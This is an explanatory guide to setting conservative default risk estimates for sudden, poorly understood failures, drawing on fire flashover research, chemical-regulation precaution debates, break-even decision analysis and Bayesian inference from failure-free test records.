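# How to set conservative default risk estimates for sudden failures whose mechanisms are poorly understood

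## What a default risk estimate is and which failures need one

A default risk estimate is a value or assumption that an assessor uses in a risk assessment when specific evidence is missing, and replaces when that evidence arrives. Engineers and regulators use these estimates in spaceflight, nuclear power, software, chemicals, building structures and fire safety. Developers of AI systems need them too, because they may have to judge the risk of an abrupt failure that nobody has yet observed.

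An assessor needs a default risk estimate when a hazard is plausible but has not yet caused any failures to count, and nobody has a model of the mechanism from which to calculate a probability. The assessment form still has a box for one. Leaving it blank has the same effect as entering zero, because the hazard then adds nothing to the total risk. People disagree about whether the assessor should enter a cautious estimate instead, but the dispute is hard to follow without a few terms.

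A discontinuous failure is one in which a small change in load, scale, time or conditions produces a large change in outcome. Nuclear engineers use the term "cliff edge effect" for an abrupt change in the state of a plant after a small deviation in one parameter, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists the term in its safety glossary. A precursor is an observable event or trend that tends to precede a failure and could warn of it, such as a bridge sagging a little more each year. A discontinuous failure may have no clear precursor, because results from just before the point of failure can look much like results from far before it.

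### Flashover as an example

Fire in a furnished room is a measurable example of this. For the first few minutes, one object burns while the rest of the room gets hotter. Then everything that can burn catches fire. Fire scientists call this change flashover. It typically takes a few seconds, according to *Verification Method C/VM2* (2025), a rulebook for fire-safety design from New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment.

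The mechanism is a feedback loop. As Mozaffari, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Study of flashover in full-scale room fires using imaging technologies*, smoke from the burning object collects in a hot layer under the ceiling, which radiates heat down onto every exposed surface in the room. The surfaces begin to decompose and give off flammable gases, which ignite. The new flames add heat and smoke to the layer, so it radiates more strongly. Thermal radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a layer at 600 °C radiates roughly 60% more than one at 500 °C. This helps explain why the last stage is so fast.

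By the usual criteria, flashover begins when the upper smoke layer reaches about 600 °C, or when about 20 kilowatts of radiant heat fall on each square metre of floor. US federal property rules contain the same two figures (FindLaw, *What is meant by “flashover”?*).

Mozaffari and colleagues burned stacks of lumber in a test room of about 2.4 by 3.6 metres, seven times, varying the fuel and the size of the opening. Five of the fires reached flashover, between 182 and 297 seconds after ignition. The two with the least wood never did. With an opening one metre square, 52 kg of wood took the room to flashover in about four minutes, but 31 kg did not cause flashover. The threshold for that opening is somewhere between those two weights, and a person in the room at flashover has almost no chance of survival.

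The weight of fuel is not a reliable guide, though. Kerber's *Analysis of Changing Residential Fire Dynamics* (2012) compared living rooms full of modern synthetic furniture with rooms furnished in the cotton and solid wood of the mid-twentieth century, starting each fire with a candle on the sofa. The three modern rooms reached flashover in 3 minutes 20 seconds, 3 minutes 40 seconds and 4 minutes 45 seconds. Two of the older-style rooms took 29 minutes 30 seconds and 34 minutes 15 seconds. The third never reached flashover, although it held the same weight of fuel per square metre as the modern room it was paired with. Earlier measurements on single chairs, also reported by Kerber, suggest why. A cotton chair and a foam chair released nearly the same total heat, but the foam chair peaked at 1,990 kilowatts after 260 seconds and the cotton one at 370 kilowatts after 910 seconds. A long, reassuring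 record from rooms with cotton furniture would have misled anyone who used it to estimate the risk in rooms with foam furniture.

Flashover has precursors, but they are of little use to an assessor who has no instrument to measure them. In the slowest of Kerber's modern rooms, heat from the smoke layer ignited the far arm of the sofa at 4 minutes 16 seconds, flames came out of the front opening at 4 minutes 20, and flashover followed at 4 minutes 45. Someone watching for flames at the opening would have had 25 seconds of warning. Firefighters are often worse placed, since they rarely know the layer temperature or the heat flux in a real building. Mozaffari and colleagues note that many rely on judgement and experience instead.

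### Suddenness and ignorance are separate properties

Flashover is still understood well enough to predict. Mozaffari and colleagues used two published formulas, the room dimensions and the amount of wood to plan which of their seven fires would flash over and roughly how fast, and all seven went as planned. Peacock, Reneke and colleagues had already reviewed the available prediction methods, from simple correlations to computer models, in *Defining Flashover for Fire Hazard Calculations* (1999). They found the estimates about as precise as the experimental data allowed.

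This understanding has limits. In one of the Canadian tests, the two formulas put the heat release needed for flashover at 1,697 and 1,157 kilowatts, but the measured figure was 1,036. In another, they gave 750 and 685, and the measured figure was 919. The formulas were too high in the first test and too low in the second, although the yes-or-no forecast was right every time. Babrauskas and Peacock (2003), in the second part of *Defining Flashover for Fire Hazard Calculations*, also found a wide range of heat release rates at flashover across experiments, and could attribute a good part of it to the length of exposure. An engineer would still call this a well-understood failure, because the remaining error has a known size and a safety margin can cover it.

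Peacock, Davis and Babrauskas (1991), in *Data for Room Fire Model Comparisons*, recount that researchers developed theories of fire after flashover from the 1950s onwards, but that a detailed understanding of the stage before it became possible only around 1975. One important step was a set of three near-identical bedroom fires, each growing from a small flame on a polyurethane mattress to flashover, in which the experimenters took several hundred measurements of temperature, radiation, gas and weight. Another was a technique for inferring a fire's heat output from the oxygen it consumes. Flashover is as sudden now as it was in 1950, but an assessor then would have needed a default for many things that an assessor today can calculate.

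Whether a failure is sudden therefore doesn't depend on how well the people assessing it understand its mechanism. Sudden and gradual failures can each be well or poorly understood, and a single burning room provides an example of each combination.

| | Engineers can model it well | Engineers cannot model it well |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Growth of the fire before flashover | The incipient stage, before steady growth begins |
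| Sudden | Flashover | Window glass falling out of its frame |

Fire growth before flashover is regular enough that, for most buildings, the New Zealand rulebook describes it with one formula, in which heat output in kilowatts equals 0.0469 times the square of the time in seconds. That gives about 170 kilowatts after one minute and 675 after two. The incipient stage, when a fire may smoulder or creep along before it takes hold, is slow but erratic, and the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment leaves it out of design calculations as "too unpredictable". Window glass stays in place until it suddenly falls out and lets in air, and designers have no dependable way to predict when a given pane will do so. This is a mild example, because the general physics of hot glass is known, but default risk estimates matter most for failures that are both sudden and hard to predict.

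### Where the missing number goes

Default risk estimates are meant to complete assessments such as probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which lists accident scenarios, estimates the probability of each and adds the probabilities. If an assessor finds three scenarios with annual probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000, the total is about 1 in 625. Adding is a good approximation as long as the probabilities are small. But the total omits any failure that nobody thought to list, however likely it is, and any that was listed without a probability.

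The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system fails on one occasion when it has to act. A sprinkler valve that sticks in one fire out of a hundred has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. If the room it protects catches fire once every 50 years on average, the valve will stick during a fire about once every 5,000 years. An assessor would normally take the 0.01 from a test record or a model of how valves stick. For a discontinuous failure with an unknown mechanism, there may be no model, and a clean test record may only mean that nobody has yet tested past the threshold where the failure begins.

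### The precautionary default

For cases like these, the most useful definition comes from chemical safety, where regulators must make decisions about many substances before anyone has fully studied their effects. *Precautionary defaults* (Sandin, Bengtsson and colleagues, 2004) defines a precautionary default as "a cautious or pessimistic assumption that is used in the absence of adequate information", and adds that the assumption should give way once such information is obtained. This condition keeps the default from being treated as a finding. It also means that the assessor should be able to say what information would count as adequate. Sandin and colleagues conclude that precautionary decisions require more science rather than less, and they list research that could supply better indicators, such as work on how a chemical's persistence relates to its effects.

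The temperature used to predict flashover shows how a precautionary default differs from a best estimate. The best single estimate of the smoke layer's temperature at flashover is around 600 °C. The New Zealand rulebook requires designers to assume 500 °C, which its commentary places at the lower end of the range expected from experiments. Calculations therefore predict flashover sooner than it would happen in most real rooms. Using 500 °C to reconstruct an actual fire would be a mistake, because the figure is meant for design, when the behaviour of the particular room is unknown.

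A precautionary default is less pessimistic than the worst case. The worst case for flashover is that it happens at the moment of ignition, and no building with people in it could pass a test on that assumption. The worst case for a probability is 1, which could be assigned to any hazard and so can't help a decision-maker judge which of two hazards deserves attention. The 500 °C figure is pessimistic but based on observations, so a critic can challenge it with better ones.

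An assessor who calls a default "conservative" should also name the harm it guards against. Sandin, in *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution*, distinguishes precaution from pessimism and argues that a precautionary action is always precautionary with respect to something, which whoever takes it should state. For example, when a window pane falls out, the fire gets more air and can grow larger, but smoke also escapes and the people inside may have longer to leave. Assuming early breakage is therefore pessimistic about the size of the fire but optimistic about the smoke. No single breakage time is cautious about both, and the New Zealand ministry asks designers to consider both situations.

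The most damaging mistake is to confuse an estimate with a tolerable-risk limit. An estimate is a judgment of how much risk there is, while a limit is the most risk somebody is willing to accept. Both are probabilities, often in the same units and sometimes in the same document, so they are easy to mix up. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025), a forum post that collects limits from many fields, gives the annual targets for ordinary buildings in the main US standard for structural loads. The target is about 1 in 33,000 for a failure that is neither sudden nor likely to spread through the structure, about 1 in 200,000 for one that is sudden or likely to spread but not both, and about 1 in 1.4 million for one that is both.

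These figures show that the standard allows less risk where a failure would come without warning, but they are not evidence of how often buildings fail suddenly. An assessor who does not know the chance of a sudden collapse and uses 1 in 1.4 million as the estimate has assumed that the building meets its target, which is what the assessment was supposed to find out. The limits on probability of failure on demand that Zamalloa-Chion lists from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, are also targets, and choosing a grade does not make a device that reliable. For systems that have to act no more than once a year, the limits run from 1 in 10 for the least demanding grade to 1 in 10,000 for the most demanding.

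### Three forms a default can take

A default can be a number, a multiplier or an assumed failure, and New Zealand's fire rules use all three. A number replaces a missing value, as when the rules use 500 °C for the unknown flashover temperature of a particular room. A multiplier increases a calculated risk or requirement to cover what the calculation leaves out, as when a designer gives a wall a fire rating of three times the period it has to hold. An assumed failure is written into the scenario so that the analyst can work out what follows. For example, a smoke barrier that has not passed a recognised test is assumed to have failed once the smoke layer reaches 200 °C, even though the real one might still be standing.

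A default number can be used in any assessment that has a place for one, but someone has to justify its size. A default multiplier needs a calculated risk to multiply, so it can't be used where nobody has calculated one, and it has no effect where the calculation gives zero. An assumed failure needs no probability, which makes it attractive where no probability can be justified, but the designer then has to pay for protection against an event that may be very rare.

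## Decide whether to assign a default at all

If an assessor leaves the estimate blank, other people will treat the hazard as if it did not exist. The assessor may still prefer to leave it blank, because all three forms of default commit somebody to a figure or an expense that the evidence does not fully support.

In many regulatory decisions about industrial chemicals, including those on hazard classes and warning labels, an untested chemical is treated like one with little or no toxicity (Hansson and Rudén, 2008, *A risk‐neutral default for chemical risk management*). A worker who picks up an unlabelled drum therefore can't tell whether the contents were tested and found safe or never tested. Not knowing a chemical's toxicity is a poor reason to expect it to be minimal, and Hansson and Rudén consider the practice hard to defend in terms of decision theory, the formal study of how to choose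 under uncertainty.

People also arrive at estimates of zero when they look for harm with methods that could not have found it. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, quotes a 1996 position statement from the Health Physics Society, an association of radiation-safety professionals. The society advised against estimating risk numerically for doses below 5 rem in a year or 10 rem in a lifetime, on top of natural background. It argued that nobody could detect extra harm at such doses, and it described zero health effects as the most likely outcome.

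Hansson answers with a hypothetical example. Suppose 1,000 people are exposed to a chemical that gives 0.5% of them a liver cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise. Doctors would notice those five cases. Now suppose another 1,000 people are exposed to a chemical that raises their rate of lung cancer from 10% to 10.5%. That is also five extra cases, but the number of lung cancers in a group this size typically varies by about nine by chance, so a study would probably miss them. Assigning zero to every undetectable risk would therefore leave out the five extra lung cancers.

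### The risk-neutral default

Hansson and Rudén propose treating an untested chemical as if it had the average toxicity of the tested chemicals in its group. They built an index of acute toxicity, meaning harm from a single or brief exposure, to calculate that average. They call the result a "risk-neutral" default because it is neither optimistic nor pessimistic, and they suggest that regulators could extend the method to other kinds of toxicity.

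Suppose five tested solvents score 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 on such an index. A risk-neutral default gives a sixth, untested solvent their average score, 2. A precautionary default, in Sandin and colleagues' sense, would be higher, perhaps the 6 of the worst solvent tested so far. The choice matters more when a regulator adds up many cases. If 100 untested solvents resemble the five tested ones, their true scores total about 200. Leaving the scores blank gives a total of 0. The risk-neutral default gives 200, although it is wrong about most of the individual solvents. The precautionary default gives 600, about three times the true total, but it will rarely understate the danger of any one solvent.

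Which of these to prefer depends partly on where the caution should go. MacGillivray (2019) defends value-neutral risk assessment against philosophers who argue that assessors can't avoid value judgements because they must decide how much evidence is enough. An assessor who agrees with MacGillivray would enter the average and leave the caution to the decision-maker, with the advantage that everyone can see where it was added.

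But if no system in the group has ever failed suddenly, the average is zero, which is no more useful to the assessor than leaving the estimate blank. The average also reflects any bias in the choice of what to test. If laboratories first test the chemicals they most suspect of being toxic, for example, the tested chemicals will be more toxic than the rest, and the default will be too high.

Risk assessors routinely fill in missing values for some parts of an assessment. AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put online the values it assumes for new chemicals when it has no reliable chemical-specific information. They include the type of container used to transport a chemical and the residue left in process equipment. These are assumptions about how much of a chemical is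 released and how much of it workers are exposed to, so they are easier to check than the probability of an event that has never happened.

### Is the number arbitrary?

A critic can fairly ask why the assessor entered a 6 rather than a 5 or a 10. Zero would be arbitrary too, but that doesn't support the 6.

A better reply comes from the literature on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should sometimes act against a possible hazard before science has established that it exists. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, defend the principle against the charges that it is ill-defined, absolutist, a cause of new risks, a mere value judgement and unscientific. They concede much of the first charge, because although other decision rules may also be vague in theory, many have years of official guidance and court cases that partly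 make up for it. To make the principle more precise, they propose specifying in advance the types of hazard it applies to, the level of evidence required, the types of measure it calls for, and whether those measures are mandatory or merely permitted.

An assessor should likewise write down the rule that produced a default number, such as "the highest score among tested solvents of this group". Critics can then dispute the rule and check whether the assessor applies it to the next solvent. An assessor who can't state a rule has no good answer to them. The National Academies warned that without underlying principles neither the EPA nor the public could judge whether the agency's defaults were wise, and that the agency could not be consistent about when to add new ones.

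Some critics object more to acting without proof than to the size of the number. Hansson replies that scientists and regulators are making different decisions. Scientists decide whether a claim is solid enough to go into a textbook, and they set a high standard because later research will build on it. A regulator decides whether the evidence is strong enough to justify changing how a factory uses a chemical. Hansson argues that these decisions are unlikely to always need the same amount of proof, though he wants regulators to use the same evidence as scientists and weigh it the same way. Sandin and colleagues add that waiting for full proof is itself a value judgement, since it treats a false alarm as worse than a missed danger.

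### Would any imaginable hazard qualify?

If an assessor can enter a number without proof, it may seem that anyone can demand one for anything. When Sweden was drafting a new environmental code, the national fishermen's association complained that the precautionary principle would end all fishing. Sandin and colleagues imagine a food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, with a 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> chance of causing cancer over a 70-year life. Even if everyone on Earth ate it for life, the chance of a single case would be below one in a billion. But because cancer is a serious harm and other colourings exist, a strict reading of the principle would seem to require a ban.

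Sandin and colleagues reply that critics have misread the precautionary principle. Its supporters ask for action when proof is incomplete, but Sandin and colleagues could find no authoritative version that asks for action without any particular evidence. Sweden's 1985 chemicals legislation, for example, required a "reasonable scientific foundation" before anybody had to take precautions.

Mere possibilities can also be excluded on logical grounds, because they cancel out. Suppose somebody suggests that a new type of pump will burst on its thousandth start from some unknown cause. It is equally possible that the old type will burst on its next start, also from an unknown cause, so the operator has no reason to choose one pump over the other. A hazard should get a default only if some evidence makes it more plausible than its opposite.

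That evidence can fall well short of an accepted mechanism. People saw rooms flash over long before scientists understood why. For a pump, the evidence might be a burst in a similar model, a partial account of how metal fatigue could spread, or a pressure reading engineers can't explain.

Sandin and colleagues also suggest a cut-off, or *de minimis* level, a probability so low that an assessor may ignore the hazard. The risk from Orange No. 17 would fall below it. They don't say where the cut-off should be, and they expect people who favour precaution to set it lower than others would.

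### When precaution points both ways

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes a more damaging criticism, that strong versions of the principle rule out every option. Sunstein accepts that regulators need not wait for certainty of harm, but strong versions require regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Because regulating, doing nothing and everything in between all carry risks, anyone who applied such a version consistently would have to reject them all. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of these risks. For instance, they notice losses more than missed gains and assume that nature is safer than technology.

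Pesticide bans are a standard example of a precaution that can itself cause harm. Pesticides can damage the environment, but banning them in a poor country can lead to crop failure and famine. Sandin and colleagues argue that the problem is how the decision is framed, because a decision-maker who considers only the pesticide's toxicity will choose badly under any rule. The precautionary principle should therefore also apply to the precautions it recommends.

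Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks this misses the point, because the contradiction can arise even when the decision-maker considers every effect. His example is antibiotics given before surgery, which prevent infections but also help resistant bacteria to evolve. A doctor can consider both effects and still not know which precaution to take. A *de minimis* cut-off does not help either if both harms are likely enough to pass it.

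Steel's own solution is a more exact version of proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the threat. Each application of the precautionary principle has a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. One version might be that people should restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. Steel then adds two tests. "Consistency" requires that the version used to justify a precaution not also count against it. "Efficiency" requires the decision-maker to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

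Climate policy shows how the tests work. Steel argues that climate change could be catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm, so the rule supports restricting emissions. The same rule then applies to the restriction. Steel cites an estimate that an effective carbon tax would cost 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050, and sees little basis for calling that a catastrophe. The rule therefore supports the tax without also opposing it. If the tax also threatened a catastrophe, this version of the rule could not justify it.

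The result depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. A reviewer of Steel's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complains that Steel never defines the word, and doubts that anyone can compare a health catastrophe with an economic one on this basis. The reviewer also worries that Steel's approach counts the same potential harms two or three times, at different stages of an assessment. Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice, but Boyer-Kassem rejects three of his premises in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*

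Sunstein's criticism applies less to default estimates than to bans, because bans can rule out every option, whereas a decision-maker can always compare estimates. The criticism does apply if the assessor gives a pessimistic default to only one option. Someone who enters a cautious figure for the chance that a new pump bursts should use the same rule for the chance that the old pump bursts if it is kept in service longer.

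### Can there be a default without a model?

Some critics say that any default, even a supposedly neutral one, depends on a model of the system. Someone who knows nothing else about either should expect trouble with the first launch of a new rocket but not with the opening of an ordinary road bridge, because new rockets often fail and ordinary bridges very rarely do. Whether uncertainty about the details is a reason for pessimism or optimism therefore depends on what the system is compared to. Arguments about catastrophes from advanced AI often stall because the two sides have different comparisons in mind and each thinks the other is overconfident.

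Starting from 50% does not avoid the problem, because that figure depends on how the outcomes are divided. Splitting the probability equally between "fails" and "doesn't fail" gives a 50% chance of failure, but splitting it equally among "fails early", "fails late" and "doesn't fail" gives a two-thirds chance.

The critics are right about this, but their objection rules out only defaults presented as free of assumptions. A default needs a comparison group and a reason for choosing it, but not an account of the mechanism. Hansson and Rudén's default for solvents relies on the assumption that untested solvents resemble tested ones, and a chemist can dispute that without knowing how any of them poisons people. The assessor should name the comparison group next to the number. If several groups seem equally suitable but give very different estimates, a single number will hide that difference.

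### Intervals and triggers

One alternative is to enter an interval. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would completely avert a loss of 200 units, and experts put the probability of the loss between 0.1% and 2%. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is between 0.2 and 4 units, which could be less or more than the safeguard's cost. The interval reflects what the experts know, but it does not settle whether to buy the safeguard.

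The decision-maker needs a further rule for that. Vlek describes several in *A Precautionary-Principled Approach Towards Uncertain Risks*. A decision-maker can judge each option by its worst expected result, a rule called "maximin expected utility". Here they would compare 4 with 1 and buy the safeguard. A decision-maker who looked only at the best expected results would compare 0.2 with 1 and not buy it.

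Vlek also describes a compromise that gives some weight, *w*, to the pessimistic end and the rest to the optimistic end. The expected loss without the safeguard is then 4*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*), which is more than 1, and so justifies buying the safeguard, whenever *w* is above about 0.21. But this compromise requires defending *w* as well as both ends of the interval. The case for caution has to come from what is at stake because, as Vlek points out, logic alone gives no reason to be pessimistic or optimistic when information about probabilities is lacking.

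Another alternative is a rule that triggers action without a probability estimate. According to Sandin and colleagues, most prescriptive versions of the precautionary principle have this form: if there is a threat, and it is uncertain, then some action is mandatory. An operator might decide to shut the plant after any unexplained pressure spike until somebody explains it. This rule is quick to apply, and nobody can delay the shutdown by arguing over a number. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend or which of two hazards to deal with first. It also implies a judgment about probability, because if each shutdown costs 1 unit and could prevent a loss of 200, the rule is worth having only if more than one spike in 200 would have led to that loss.

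### The break-even test

This calculation works for any safeguard and often removes the need for an exact estimate. If *p* is the probability of the 200-unit loss, the expected loss without the safeguard is 200*p*. The safeguard costs 1, so it is worth buying if *p* is above 1/200, or 0.5%.

An assessor who thinks the probability is 1% and a colleague who thinks it is 10% don't need to agree, because both would buy the safeguard. They only have to defend the claim that the probability exceeds 0.5%. Sandin and colleagues likewise observe, about *de minimis* cut-offs, that deciding whether a probability is below some level takes less information than estimating it. The test is also consistent with Sunstein's view that spending to prevent a small chance of disaster can make sense, as when governments pay to reduce the risk of terrorist attacks.

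Vlek derives a more general version from an example in which an unattended suitcase is found on a Dutch train. The authorities can stop all trains between Amsterdam and The Hague or let them run. He gives the possible outcomes invented scores from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

| | Suitcase is harmless | Suitcase is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Let the trains run | 100 | 0 |
| Stop the trains | 60 | 80 |

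A needless stop loses 40 points, lowering the score from 100 to 60. A justified stop gains 80 points, raising it from 0 to 80. The break-even probability of a bomb is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which is 40/120, or about 33%. If the chance of a bomb is 20%, the trains should run, because the expected score is 80 for running and 64 for stopping.

Vlek then supposes that somebody regards an explosion as much worse than these scores imply. Since the scale already ends at 0, he moves the other scores closer together, so that a needless stop scores 90 and a justified one 95. The break-even probability falls to 10/105, or about 9.5%. With the same 20% chance of a bomb, stopping the trains is now better, by 91 to 80. People who disagree about this decision may therefore be disagreeing about how bad the outcomes are rather than about the probability.

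The 0.5% figure also depends on the assumptions about the safeguard. If the safeguard would avert only half the loss, the break-even probability doubles to 1%. If it would avert the whole loss but create new risks with an expected loss of 0.5 units, its total cost is 1.5 units and the break-even probability is 0.75%. Including those risks is a practical answer to Sunstein, because it counts the dangers of acting as well as those of not acting.

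The break-even test is less helpful for enormous losses. If the loss is 2 billion units, a safeguard costing 1 unit breaks even at a failure probability of 1 in 2 billion, and nobody can say whether the probability of a poorly understood failure is above or below that. Almost any proposed disaster would pass the test if the supposed loss were large enough. In such cases, the decision depends on whether there is credible evidence for the hazard.

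### Conditions for entering a default

The first condition for a default is a credible route to harm. Someone should be able to describe, even incompletely, how the loss could happen, or point to a similar system where it did.

The loss should also be severe or irreversible, because people can usually learn about smaller, repairable failures by letting them happen. The Rio Declaration of 1992, the best-known statement of the precautionary principle, likewise refers to "serious or irreversible damage". Both terms are vague, though. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that Steel uses "irreversible" for damage that takes a long time to repair, and asks how long that time must be. An assessor can avoid the problem by stating the loss directly, for example as a number of deaths or months without electricity.

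A default is appropriate only if evidence is missing and would be too slow or expensive to obtain before the decision. Vlek treats postponing the decision in order to run a test as a third option, which the decision-maker should score like the others. In his original suitcase example, letting the trains run scores 80. If officers could check the suitcase with perfect accuracy, the trains would run in the 80% of cases where it was harmless and stop in the other 20%, for an expected score of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96. The check is therefore worth up to 16 points if the suitcase doesn't explode in the meantime, and a less accurate check would be worth less.

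Finally, the assessor should assign a default only if its value could change a decision. If every credible probability is above the break-even point, the assessor can recommend the safeguard without choosing among them, and if every one is below it, the assessor can likewise advise against the safeguard. In either case, recording the comparison is enough.

In 1950, a decision about whether a hotel needed sprinklers could have met all four conditions. People had seen furnished rooms catch fire all at once, guests could die, nobody could calculate when it would happen, and the decision to buy sprinklers might depend on the risk estimate. Today the same decision would often fail the condition that evidence is missing. When a hazard fails any of the conditions, the assessor should still write its name in the box and explain why it has no number, so that nobody later assumes the risk is zero.

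## Work out what failure-free experience can and cannot show

When a hazard does need a default, often the only evidence available is that the system has run many times without failing. Suppose a shutdown valve has closed correctly all 3,000 times it had to. A failure probability of zero would fit that record, but so would 1 in 10,000. Statisticians have three standard ways to turn such a record into a failure probability, and for this valve the highest result is six times the lowest.

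### Three answers to "no failures in *n* trials"

All three methods assume that the trials are independent and that each has the same unknown failure probability, *p*. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

One method is to find how large *p* could be before a clean record became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the limit is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* is about 3/*n*. For the valve, this 95% upper bound is 1 in 1,000. A valve that failed more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. The bound does not mean there is a 95% chance that the valve is better than 1 in 1,000, because the calculation leaves out how likely a good valve was in the first place.

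The other two methods do consider it. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of *p* before the tests, and update it with Bayes' theorem. Updating means multiplying the prior weight on each value of *p* by the chance that a valve with that value would pass all the tests, then rescaling the results so they add up to 1. Laplace's prior treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Jeffreys's prior puts more weight near 0 and near 1, in a way that gives consistent answers whether the assessor works with probabilities or odds.

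Both priors are Beta distributions, which makes updating simple. Each Beta distribution has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). A failure adds 1 to *a* and a clean trial adds 1 to *b*. Laplace's prior starts with both at 1, so after *n* clean trials the mean is 1/(*n* + 2). Jeffreys's starts with both at 0.5, so the mean is 0.5/(*n* + 1). In each case the mean is also the probability that the next trial fails.

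| Method | Formula | Result for *n* = 3,000 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% upper bound | about 3/*n* | 1 in 1,000 | A worse valve would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record |
| Laplace | 1/(*n* + 2) | 1 in 3,002 | Chance of failure on the next trial, if every *p* was equally likely beforehand |
| Jeffreys | 0.5/(*n* + 1) | 1 in 6,002 | Chance of failure on the next trial, if values near 0 and 1 were more likely beforehand |

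Much of the gap comes from comparing a bound with an average. Laplace's prior also implies a 95% chance that *p* is below about 1 in 1,000, which is almost exactly the upper bound in the first row. An assessor adding up expected risks should use one of the averages. The bound is more cautious, but the sum of ten 95% bounds is far more pessimistic than any one of them.

The rest of the gap comes from the priors, and neither clearly describes what anyone believes about a shutdown valve. Laplace's prior implies that an untested valve will fail half the time. With plenty of failures to count, the data would outweigh the prior. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) point out that assessors of catastrophic failures lack such data. Engineers usually redesign a system after a catastrophe, which makes the earlier data obsolete,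 so only failure-free data build up. They therefore consider any convenient standard prior questionable.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An alternative is conservative Bayesian inference, which involves stating only the beliefs one can defend and assuming the worst about everything else. Many different priors fit those beliefs, and the method finds the one that gives the least favourable answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a version for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

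Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system's probability of failure on demand is at most 1 in 10,000, but will specify nothing else about that probability. The system then handles 1,000 demands without failing. How confident can the assessor be that the failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000?

The stated belief puts 90% of the prior weight at or below 1 in 10,000 and 10% above it, but the weight could lie anywhere within those ranges. After the tests, confidence in the claim is the share of the remaining weight that lies at or below 1 in 1,000. The worst prior makes this share as small as possible.

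The whole 90% supports the claim, so the worst case puts it where the clean record reduces it most. Among systems with failure probabilities up to 1 in 10,000, those at exactly 1 in 10,000 are the least likely to pass 1,000 tests, so the whole 90% goes there.

The other 10% can lie anywhere above 1 in 10,000. Any of it between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 would still support the claim, so the worst prior puts none there. Among systems that violate the claim, those with failure rates just above 1 in 1,000 are the most likely to pass the tests. A valve that failed half the time would have failed a test almost at once, but one that fails slightly more than once in 1,000 demands could easily pass them all. The worst prior therefore puts all of the 10% just above 1 in 1,000, so it has probability at only two points.

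The rest is arithmetic:

- Weight remaining at 1 in 10,000: 0.9 × 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup> = 0.9 × 0.905 = 0.814
- Weight remaining just above 1 in 1,000: 0.1 × 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> = 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037
- Confidence in the claim: 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037) = 95.7%

The assessor was already 90% confident before the tests, so 1,000 demands without a failure added less than six percentage points. But no prior consistent with that initial belief can give a confidence below 95.7%.

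Conservative Bayesian inference can require more or less failure-free experience than the standard methods, depending on how sure the assessor was beforehand. This assessor would reach 95% confidence after 830 demands without a failure, whereas the upper-bound method requires 2,995. An assessor who was only 10% sure of the 1 in 10,000 figure would need about 5,710. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for the claim that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The upper-bound method requires 275 million miles without a death. Conservative Bayesian inference requires 69 million for someone who was already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than people, and 476 million for someone who was 10% sure.

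The estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior belief, which the assessor has to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later proved as good as their designers intended. For a failure that nobody understands, there may be no such history, and then a 90% belief would be hard to defend.

The belief also limits what the tests can show. The assessor has not said how much of the 90%, if any, lies below a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, so all of it might lie at exactly that figure. The worst-case confidence in a claim of 1 in 20,000 is therefore zero, and it stays at zero even after a million demands without a failure. Anyone making the stricter claim needs separate grounds for it.

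### No prior is worst for every question

Zhao and colleagues warn against finding the worst prior once and reusing it for every later calculation. The worst prior depends on the question, and the worst prior for one question can never give a more pessimistic answer to another question than that question's own worst prior does. Any error from reusing a prior therefore makes the result too optimistic, even though the assessor thinks it is conservative.

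After the same 1,000 clean demands, the assessor in the example might also ask for the average failure probability, which is the chance that the next demand fails, or for the chance that the next 1,000 demands all succeed. In both cases, 90% of the weight stays at 1 in 10,000, but the remaining 10% has to move to a different failure probability.

| Question | Least favourable place for the other 10% | Worst-case answer |
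|---|---|---|
| How confident can I be in a bound of 1 in 1,000? | Just above 0.00100 | 95.7% |
| What is the chance that the next demand fails? | 0.00114 | 1 in 7,180 |
| What is the chance that the next 1,000 demands all succeed? | 0.00082 | 88.1% |

The points differ because a bad system affects each answer differently. A system breaks a bound even if it exceeds it only slightly, but it raises the average failure probability most when it is worse than that and still not bad enough for the tests to have exposed it.

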